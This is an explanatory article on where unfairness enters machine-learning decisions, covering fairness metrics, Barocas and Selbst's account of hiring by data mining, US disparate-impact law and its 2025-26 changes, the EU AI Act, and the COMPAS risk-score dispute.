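# Sources of unfairness in machine-learning decisions, and why no single technical measure detects them all

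## How a prediction becomes a decision, and where unfairness can enter

Employers, banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use machine-learning systems to help them make decisions about people. A machine-learning system is a program that extracts patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases. A bank, for instance, can use the records of earlier borrowers to derive a rule for estimating whether the next one will repay. The system usually produces a score or a recommendation, which a staff member often then acts on. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether this process treats people fairly. According to Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the field's first tools were statistical conditions on a system's outputs, such as equal rates of favorable predictions for different racial groups.

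Such a condition applies to one point in a longer process. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) drew the process as a chain and marked five sources of unfairness along it: the world, the input data, the system with its training data, the interpretation of the output, and the human decision. They concluded that not every technical measure (a test or repair that runs on data or on a system) can detect every kind of unfairness, and that removing one source may leave others in place. They cited a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on data mining and US discrimination law for the claim that unfairness has many sources.

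Biewer and colleagues argue for these conclusions in a few sentences and do not test them. The conclusions are modest in form, since one test that misses one kind of unfairness is enough to prove the point about detection. Evidence is needed on which tests miss which sources in practice, and on how much unfairness remains after a repair.

### From the world to a decision and back

Suppose Ruth applies for a sales job. The employer has more applications than its staff can read, so it uses a system that scores every applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter looks at the scores and picks people to interview.

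The chain starts before Ruth applies, and unfairness can already enter there. Biewer and colleagues give the example of girls in Afghanistan whom the Taliban exclude from education. These girls are at a disadvantage in any later selection, however well it works. Ruth's case is milder. The firms in her town have long hired through the owners' friends, and because she knows none of them, she has less sales experience than she would otherwise have. Her file can be accurate and still reflect the effects of that hiring practice.

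Unfairness can enter next through the input data, the record of Ruth that goes into the finished system. The record can omit something crucial or group things unsuitably. Ruth ran a market stall for four years, but the application form has fields only for salaried jobs, so her record shows a four-year gap, while an applicant who did the same work in a salaried shop job gets credit for it.

The system itself can add unfairness through a faulty algorithm or its training data, the past examples it learned from. If nearly all the employer's past salespeople were men, the system had few examples of successful women to learn from, so Ruth's score is a less reliable prediction than a man's.

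Suppose Ruth scores 61 and another applicant scores 64. If scores are typically off by ten points, the three-point gap means very little, and a recruiter who does not know this will rank Ruth lower for no good reason. Here the unfairness enters when the recruiter interprets the scores. It can also enter at the decision, if a recruiter understands the scores but passes Ruth over because he would rather work with men.

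The decision also affects later applications and training data. The man who gets the job gains experience, so Ruth will be at a greater disadvantage when she next applies. The employer also acquires a performance record for him and none for her, so the next batch of training data includes one more man. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes this effect as part of a feedback loop, in which people's responses to decisions change the patterns that a system models. In one of the book's examples, a low published forecast of a house's price puts buyers off, and the house sells for less.

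Checking only final decisions can also miss unfairness at an earlier step. Biewer and colleagues imagine a system that marks down an applicant with an excellent CV because of their age. The employer rightly rejects the applicant because it knows they forged their diploma. The outcome is fair, but the system is still unfair and will mark down the next older applicant too.

### Input data and training data

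Input data and training data are easy to confuse because both are tables about people, often with the same columns, and "biased data" can refer to either. But every training example has a label, and Ruth's record has none. A label is the recorded value of the target variable, the measurable quantity that developers build a system to predict. The employer wants good salespeople and might choose managers' review scores as its target variable. Each past employee's review score is then a label. Nobody knows yet what score Ruth would earn, so the employer wants a prediction.

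*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses the example of a loan system built on 1,000 past cases. The developers might train on 600, use 100 to compare candidate versions, and hold back 300 for a final test. A new loan applicant belongs to none of these sets and may not resemble the people in them. The 300 test cases also come from the same collection process as the other 700. If that process recorded some people badly, the test cases have the same fault, and the system can still score well on them.

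The two kinds of data also differ in how many people a fault can affect. The missing market stall harms Ruth and others with similar histories. If her record is corrected, the same system may give her a better score. A fault in the training data changes the rule that the system applies to everyone, so an accurate record does not protect an applicant. The same fault can affect both kinds of data. If the form had no field for market stalls when the past employees applied, the system had no examples showing that people who have run a stall tend to sell well. Adding the field to today's form will do little until new training data include it.

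Labels need particular scrutiny. Barocas and colleagues point out that a biased definition of the target variable, which the labels record, is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to what the employer really wanted to predict, while a bias in another column may not. Review scores reflect managers' prejudices. The number of sales closed looks more objective, but it depends on customers, who may warm to some salespeople more than others, and on the workplace, which may be hostile to some staff.

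### Two engineers and the same repair

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, opens with a hypothetical example about two engineers. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers of men and women are equal, and the detector improves on women. Her co-worker uses human ratings of job candidates to build a system that predicts who is suitable, and it rates women as suitable much less often than men. Encouraged by her success, he collects many more records of women, but the results don't change.

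The smile detector had too few examples of women. The hiring system had bad labels, because it used biased human ratings in place of actual qualification. Suppose raters give a woman 6 where they would give an equally qualified man 7. A system trained on those ratings learns the one-point penalty, and increasing the number of rated women from one thousand to ten thousand only makes its estimate of that penalty more precise.

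Suresh and Guttag express this as a series of functions. A function *s* determines which people end up in the dataset, and a function *t* turns the quality of interest, such as qualification, into a recorded label, such as a rating. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*. Anyone who tries to repair a system this way is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the labels are acceptable.

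In the 2021 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag replace the smile detector with a heart-attack detector. It misses more heart attacks in women, and training it on more records of women who had heart attacks improves it. But elsewhere in the paper they note that a recorded diagnosis is a poor stand-in for a disease that doctors overlook more often in some groups. If doctors overlook heart attacks in women, new records will repeat the omission, and extra data will help only in part. A system can have both too few examples of a group and bad labels for it.

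Their list divides the chain more finely than Biewer and colleagues do. The 2019 version has six sources, and the 2021 version adds a seventh, learning bias.

| Source in Suresh and Guttag | Place in the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | World | Accurate data still reflect past exclusion from an occupation |
| Representation bias | Training data | About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1 percent from China |
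| Measurement bias | Input data and training data | A factory watches one site more strictly and so records more errors there |
| Aggregation bias | System | One model for all diabetes patients, although a standard blood marker differs by ethnicity and sex |
| Learning bias | System | A training method that protects privacy weakens the influence of rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | Testing, before use | A benchmark contains few members of a group, so poor results for that group barely lower the total |
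| Deployment bias | Output and decision | Courts use a tool that predicts future crime to help set the length of sentences |

Evaluation bias lets a faulty system be used to score Ruth, but it doesn't change the score itself. The chain described by Biewer and colleagues has no separate link for it.

The finer division is most useful for choosing repairs, because a repair aimed at one source can fail against another or even make it harder to fix. Aggregation bias needs a model that takes group differences into account. Methods that make predictions independent of group membership, which might make sense in hiring, will probably not fix it. In the 2019 version, Suresh and Guttag expected changes in sampling to do little against historical bias. In the 2021 version, they allowed that developers might counter it by deliberately over-sampling or under-sampling, so that the training data no longer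 reflect that history.

### Four tests and the data they need

Whether a difference in treatment is unfair is a moral judgment, and people disagree about it. In 2018, 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that share, and observe that accurate data cannot settle the question. Google changed its results to show more women. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases similarly, without a justifying reason, and they think that what counts as a justifying reason largely cannot be formalized. Tests of fairness formalize parts of this judgment. Barocas and colleagues hold that each of the main statistical tests reflects a different moral intuition, and that passing any one of them is not enough to show that a system is fair.

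An invented example shows how much the tests' results can differ. A hundred people from group A and a hundred from group B apply for a job, and the system recommends some of them for interview. The base rate, the share of applicants who would do well in the job, is 60 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do well | 60 | 30 |
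| Would do well, and the system recommends them | 48 | 24 |
| Would not do well, but the system recommends them | 4 | 7 |
| All recommendations | 52 | 31 |

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ = 1 means that the system selects a person and A is the person's group. Here the rates are 52 and 31 percent, so the system fails the test. The test is based on the intuition that all groups have an equal claim to the opportunity. It needs only the system's outputs and each person's group, so the employer can run it on the day of selection, before anyone knows how the new staff turn out. But because it uses no information about later performance, it can miss careless selection. Barocas and colleagues describe a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company passes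 the test, but its carelessly chosen recruits then do worse on average, and their group acquires a bad track record.

**Equalized odds** requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. Here it is 80 percent in both groups (48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, which is 10 percent in both groups (4 of 40 and 7 of 70). The system therefore passes equalized odds, although it fails demographic parity. If the employer added recommendations in group B until the selection rates matched, the system would no longer pass equalized odds. Group B would need 52 recommendations, but only 30 people there would do well, so at least 22 of the other 70 would be recommended. Group B's false positive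 rate would then be at least 31 percent, compared with 10 percent in group A.

Equalized odds focuses on who is harmed by a system's mistakes. A false positive benefits the person in hiring but may mean jail in a system that predicts crime, and this difference often causes confusion. The test needs the system's outputs, group membership and the true outcome for everyone, including people the system did not select. But an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Developers therefore usually run the test on past examples and treat the recorded label as the true outcome. If managers underrated group B, perhaps 45 of its members would have done well but only 30 were labeled as doing so, and the system would still pass the test.

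**Calibration** requires that a given score correspond to the same observed rate of the outcome in every group. If 70 percent of the people in group A with a score of 70 do well, so should 70 percent of those in group B with that score. The system in the example has only two possible outputs, and they are not calibrated. Among the people it recommends, 48 of 52 in group A would do well (92 percent), compared with 24 of 31 in group B (77 percent). A recruiter who treats every recommendation alike misjudges one group or the other. Checking calibration requires scores, groups and outcomes, and enough people at each score to compare. An employer that hires only high scorers can check it only for them, because it has no outcomes for the rest.

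All three tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and employers may not have that information. The tests are also unreliable for small groups, because among ten applicants, one more recommendation raises the selection rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara finds that standard measures often flag disparities in small subgroups that are essentially noise, and miss real disparities in large groups because the threshold for flagging them is fixed.

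**Individual fairness** compares individuals rather than groups and requires that similar people receive similar outputs, a version of Aristotle's rule about treating like cases alike. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that the difference between two people's outputs be at most a constant L times the difference between the people: d_out(P(x), P(y)) ≤ L · d_in(x, y), where P is the system, x and y are the two inputs, and each d measures a distance. If L is 200 points per unit of distance, and two applicants' records lie 0.02 apart, their scores may differ by at most four points. The test requires access to the system's outputs and a measure of how similar two applicants are for the job in question, but not data on outcomes or group membership. Choosing that measure brings back the moral disagreement, since somebody has to decide whether four years at a market stall resemble four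 years in a shop. Biewer and colleagues, who built a monitor on a generalized form of this condition, see no measure that would suit every setting.

The distance is also measured between records. Ruth's record shows a four-year gap, and so does the record of an applicant who really did nothing for four years. If the two records are otherwise alike, the system gives both applicants the same score, which satisfies the test. The shop worker's record is far from Ruth's, so their scores can differ widely without failing the test. A check on individual fairness therefore doesn't detect that Ruth's four years of selling are missing from her record.

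## Barocas and Selbst on hiring by data mining

Biewer and colleagues cited *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) for the many sources of unfairness. In that article, Barocas, a researcher on the social effects of machine learning, and Selbst, a lawyer, asked how an employer with no wish to discriminate in hiring could still do so through data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of records. They also asked whether US law could do much about it. In July 2015 they took the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Most of the examples below come from *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which they prepared together.

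### How a search for good employees goes wrong

An employer that wants a computer to identify good salespeople must define "good". Suppose women at the firm sell as much as men but leave sooner because the firm schedules late shifts that clash with child care. The model will rate men and women alike if the employer defines "good" by sales, but will rate women lower if the employer defines it by length of stay. Both definitions are defensible, and Barocas and Selbst expect reasonable people to disagree about them. They conclude that an employer has no chance of avoiding effects on protected groups (those that discrimination law covers, such as women and racial minorities) unless it considers those effects when it picks the definition. Barocas's lecture slides, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), add that this choice can matter far more than the accuracy of the predictions.

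The employer then needs past examples, and prejudice may have shaped their labels. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer that has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject such applicants, even if the records omit their sex and race. A model can also learn prejudice from performance reviews in which managers underrated disabled staff who did the job as well as anyone else.

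The sample may be skewed even when the labels are accurate. In another of their examples, a firm employs a few excellent older workers whose backgrounds differ from those of its many excellent younger workers. The model will mostly learn what successful young employees have in common and will undervalue older applicants. According to the slides, the sample is hard to correct because the firm's own files don't show the right proportions, so analysts need an independent way to find them.

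A third difficulty is that the records may be too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook competent people in those groups more often. More detailed information would help, and Barocas and Selbst report that some recruiting companies had used public data to find skilled people with unusual backgrounds, which made their clients' workforces more diverse. But detailed assessment costs money, whereas employers learn the name of an applicant's university for free. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether that expense can justify assessing some groups less accurately.

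Their best-known example of a proxy comes from Evolv, a company that built tools for employers with high staff turnover. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Because American neighborhoods are often racially segregated, the company realized that distance could also be closely correlated with race and left it out, though other companies used it. The testimony gives no figures for either correlation, so the example shows that the conflict arises in practice but not how severe it was. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track group membership before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer may use it anyway.

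Finally, an employer might discriminate on purpose and use data mining to hide it, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. The employer could search for an innocent-looking feature that reveals race and then hire based on it. The slides list other methods, such as knowingly collecting skewed data or insisting that prejudiced past decisions are reliable examples. Barocas and Selbst worry less about masking than about accidental discrimination. They argue that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way of hiding it.

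### Models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good"

Barocas and Selbst sort the unintentional problems into two groups. In the first, models are "not good enough" and misjudge people because the labels are prejudiced, the sample is skewed or the records are coarse. Better data can help with all three, but the kind of data needed depends on the problem. A skewed sample needs records of the people it leaves out, and prejudiced labels need replacing.

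Other models are "too good" in that they predict what the employer wants to know, but disadvantage a group because the predicted outcome really is unevenly distributed between groups. In an invented version of the Evolv case, an employer wants staff who will stay at least a year. At any given distance from work, people in the two groups are equally likely to stay, but more of group B live far away.

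| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Live near work | 70 | 30 |
| Live near work and would stay | 56 | 24 |
| Live far from work | 30 | 70 |
| Live far from work and would stay | 18 | 42 |

If the employer hires only people who live nearby, it selects 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The model behind this policy predicts that 80 percent of nearby applicants would stay, compared with 60 percent of distant ones. These predictions are accurate for both groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Ten times as many records of the same kind would not change these percentages.

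The example also suggests that the categories overlap, because distance is partly a coarse feature as well as a proxy. In group B, 42 people live far away and would have stayed. An employer that knew who had a car or a direct bus might have found many of them, so better data would help. They would not remove the whole gap, though, and in the words of the slides would "more precisely map the contours of inequality". Even an employer with perfect foresight would select 74 people from group A and 66 from group B, because that is how many would stay.

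Reducing the remaining gap would require a change in the job or in the world. Barocas and Selbst object that data mining treats an employee's future performance as independent of working conditions. An employer can change some of those conditions, for instance by offering on-the-job training or making the workplace more family-friendly. Scheduling shifts to fit the bus timetable might keep more of group B's workers who live far away than any improvement to the model would.

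### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported on the project in October 2018, citing five people familiar with it. Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

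Amazon's engineers edited the models to make them neutral to those terms. But each model recognized some 50,000 terms, and many of the others could also carry information about sex. The models favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. An engineer can see that "women's" reveals sex and remove it, but hardly anyone would think to remove "executed". If the engineers had removed every word that men and women use at different rates, the models would have had few words left to use. Barocas calls this problem redundant encoding, meaning that a dataset contains the same fact about a person in many different columns. Amazon had no guarantee that the models would not sort applicants by sex in some other way, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

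Dastin also reported that Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so the company had another reason to abandon it besides sex bias. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

It is also unclear from Dastin's report which of Barocas and Selbst's mechanisms was at work. The shortage of women in the data, which is the usual explanation, makes predictions about women unreliable but not necessarily unfavorable. If the few women in the records had done as well as the men by whatever measure the models learned from, the word "women's" would not have counted against anyone. The labels probably contributed too, for example if the models learned to prefer résumés that resembled those of past hires.

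### Where the mechanisms fall on the chain

Biewer and colleagues drew the chain from world to decision. Barocas and Selbst instead follow the steps of data mining, and the two accounts only partly overlap.

| Mechanism | Place on the chain | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the target variable | System and its training data | A different definition |
| Tainted labels | Training data | New labels from a less biased process |
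| Skewed sample | Training data | More records of the missing people |
| Coarse features | Input data and training data | More detailed records, at a cost |
| Proxies | World, by way of accurate records | A change in the job or the world, or a decision to give up some accuracy |
| Masking | Any point that the employer controls | Evidence of the employer's intent |

Barocas and Selbst say little about the last two links, the interpretation of the output and the human decision. The employer in their account mostly acts on what the model predicts. Their list doesn't cover mistakes such as a recruiter reading too much into a three-point gap between two scores.

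### The disparate-impact case in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Treating someone worse because of one of these is disparate treatment, and masking would fall under it. The other mechanisms involve no intent to discriminate, so a worker harmed by them needs the doctrine of disparate impact, which applies to neutral-looking practices that burden a protected group more and lack adequate justification. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

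To win a case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes unequal effects. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

For the first step, federal agencies use the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the earlier example, a system recommended 52 of 100 applicants from group A and 31 of 100 from group B. The ratio of these rates is about 0.60, so the system fails the rule, although it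 passed equalized odds. With 42 recommendations in group B, the ratio would be 0.81, and the system would pass while still failing demographic parity. The 80 percent threshold is only a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if very few people applied.

At the second step, the Guidelines call for the employer to validate the practice by producing evidence that it measures or predicts something important to the job. Barocas and Selbst think this step can catch a badly chosen target. In their example, an employer rejects someone because a web search for the person's name brings up an advertisement hinting at a criminal record, even though a record is irrelevant to the job. The employer would struggle to justify that rejection. But once the target is legitimate, an employer can usually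 validate a model by showing that its predictions correlate with performance. Data mining is a method for finding such correlations, so a "too good" model is likely to pass this step.

### How biased labels pass validation

Barocas and Selbst argue that biased labels often prevent the law from working better against models that are "not good enough". Such a model should fail validation because its predictions are faulty, but the employer checks them against those same biased labels, as developers do when they test for equalized odds.

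Suppose a firm has 100 male and 100 female employees, and 50 of each are actually good at the job. Managers label all 50 good men as good, but only 30 of the good women. A model trained on these labels recommends 50 men (48 of them labeled good) and 30 women (27 of them labeled good). If later applicants follow the same pattern, women's selection rate will be 60 percent of men's, which is low enough for a worker to establish unequal effects under the four-fifths rule.

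The firm then validates the model by showing that it agrees with the firm's performance records for 190 of the 200 employees, or 95 percent. At the third step, the worker needs a better alternative. Even if she found a flawless model, one that picks out exactly the 50 good men and the 50 good women, it would agree with the records only 90 percent of the time, because the records are wrong about 20 women. It would therefore look worse than the firm's model, despite being fairer and more accurate.

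A real plaintiff would have no flawless model to offer. She might be able to show that the results are unequal but not identify the cause, and Barocas and Selbst doubt that a court would then find that the employer had refused an alternative nobody can name. Many employers also buy their software and cannot change how it works. If courts read business necessity more strictly and allowed only tests that measure a true minimum requirement for the job, these models would not qualify. Barocas and Selbst say this would also nearly end data mining in hiring, which they don't want because they think careful data mining could reduce discrimination.

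### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Barocas and Selbst wrote when the EEOC still pursued disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the order directed all federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The EEOC's enforcement plan still named hiring technology as a focus, but Seyfarth Shaw observed that the order made it difficult to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally. According to Representative Bobby Scott's *Scott Letter to Chair Lucas*, the agency announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations.

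A larger change followed on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion keeps the three steps but makes each one easier for employers. It treats employment practices as presumptively job-related, so an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and must offer an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost. The opinion also calls the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful and counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that correlates a test with job performance.

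On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. This reading removes most of the protection against the accidental discrimination that Barocas and Selbst described. A firm with biased labels would not need its 95 percent validation result, because a plausible connection to the job would be enough.

The opinion's constitutional argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Office of Legal Counsel also regards neutral-looking measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that logic, even Evolv's decision to drop distance from its model might be suspect. Barocas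 and Selbst had anticipated this kind of conflict between two theories of discrimination law, one that forbids classifying people by group and one that aims to end the subordination of disadvantaged groups. Many technical repairs are acceptable only under the second theory.

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and does not address how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII. The objection has merit because the majority left the disparate-impact provisions in place. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. Title VII has not changed, and workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits.

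The EEOC has meanwhile begun to withdraw its older guidance. On October 28, 2026, it voted 2–1 to rescind a 2012 document that cautioned employers about using arrest and conviction records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It may also rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no news of a final rule had appeared by early December. Under the EEOC's plan, other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

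### The EU AI Act

The European Union instead regulates how developers build certain systems. Its AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

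These duties work best against skewed samples. Tainted labels arguably count as errors, but a provider has to notice them first. A dataset can also be complete, representative and correct and still contain a proxy like Evolv's. The duty to look for discriminatory bias might cover that case, but the article doesn't specify how much accuracy a provider must give up to remove it.

These duties do not apply to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

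One part of the amendment already applies. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which is needed to test whether a system treats ethnic groups fairly. The original EU Artificial Intelligence Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the exception to organizations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, on the ground that biases can arise there too. *Article 4a* of the amended Act sets strict conditions. The exception applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not allow an effective check, and the organization must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Under these conditions, an employer may now test its screening system for ethnic bias, but Article 4a does not require it to.

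## COMPAS: a risk score in a world of unequal arrest rates

Unequal base rates, which Barocas and Selbst discussed in hiring, are also at the center of the best-known dispute over algorithmic fairness. It concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), risk-assessment software that Northpointe, now Equivant, developed for the criminal justice system. Defendants answer a long questionnaire, usually within a day of going to jail, and the software turns their answers and some official records into scores from 1 to 10. One score estimates the risk of a new offense within two years. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

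### Two readings of the same table

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people assessed before trial and matched them to later court and jail records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, left out traffic tickets, and treated a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

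| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, without a new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of people with a new arrest whom the score missed) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (share of flagged people with a new arrest) | 63% | 59% |

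ProPublica relied on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. COMPAS therefore fails equalized odds by a wide margin.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that the score's precision was roughly equal for black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed this for flags set at 5 or higher and found the score approximately calibrated, as other researchers had before her. But she found that the gap in error rates persisted at the higher cutoff that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. The gap shrank when she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge,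 but among people with no new arrest, black defendants still had 1.72 times the odds of a high score that white defendants had.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in ProPublica's data that Northpointe had missed when it analyzed the same files. ProPublica could not observe people screened after April 1, 2014, for two full years. It correctly dropped those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Without the 998, the base rate falls from 51 to 43 percent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants. Precision falls to 55 percent for black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants, and the gap between them grows from four points to six. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because false positive rates depend only on people without a new arrest and so do not change.

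### Why equal precision forces unequal error rates

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of people wrongly flagged, but they use different denominators. Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, while ProPublica measured the share of people without a new arrest who had been flagged. The two measures are linked through the base rate, which is the share of all people scored who had a new arrest.

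Take 100 people with base rate *p*, and call the precision PPV (for positive predictive value) and the true positive rate TPR. The tool correctly flags 100 × *p* × TPR people. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the 100 × (1 − *p*) people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose that a tool's PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people have a new arrest, and the tool flags 30 of them. Those 30 must make up 60 percent of all flags, so the tool also flags 20 of the 50 people without a new arrest, or 40 percent. In group B, 30 people have a new arrest. The tool flags 18 of them and 12 of the 70 people without a new arrest, or 17 percent. Although PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, a person without a new arrest is more than twice as likely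 to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Chouldechova concluded more generally that if base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision for each group cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Under the formula, a tool that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception, because both groups' false positive rates are then zero.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people without it. A method can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

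A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

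Demographic parity conflicts with both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier proofs. The conflict with equal error rates follows from the formula for a group's selection rate, *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate. If groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the tool predicts no better than a lottery.

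A court that uses a risk score therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up. Using ProPublica's original figures, Chouldechova calculated that if precision stayed equal and the false positive rate for black defendants fell to the white level, the score would miss about 70 percent of the black defendants with a new arrest, up from 28 percent. She thought it might be better in some cases to accept unequal precision, for instance by setting different cutoffs for the two groups. Different cutoffs would treat defendants with identical scores differently because of their race, which raises the legal problem of racial classification.

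### Exact and approximate equality

The theorems are most restrictive when equality has to be exact, and few people would object to a gap of one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. But Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed precision, false positive rates and false negative rates to differ between groups by up to five points, and found many combinations that meet this standard when base rates are less than 20 points apart.

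Bell and colleagues then looked for such combinations in five real datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes and US census responses. They found acceptable selections for a task about commuting times in New York, where base rates by race ranged from 49 to 69 percent. They found none for a Ukrainian exam in German, where the rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. The level of the base rates matters as well as the gap between them, because rates near 50 percent make the tests easier to reconcile.

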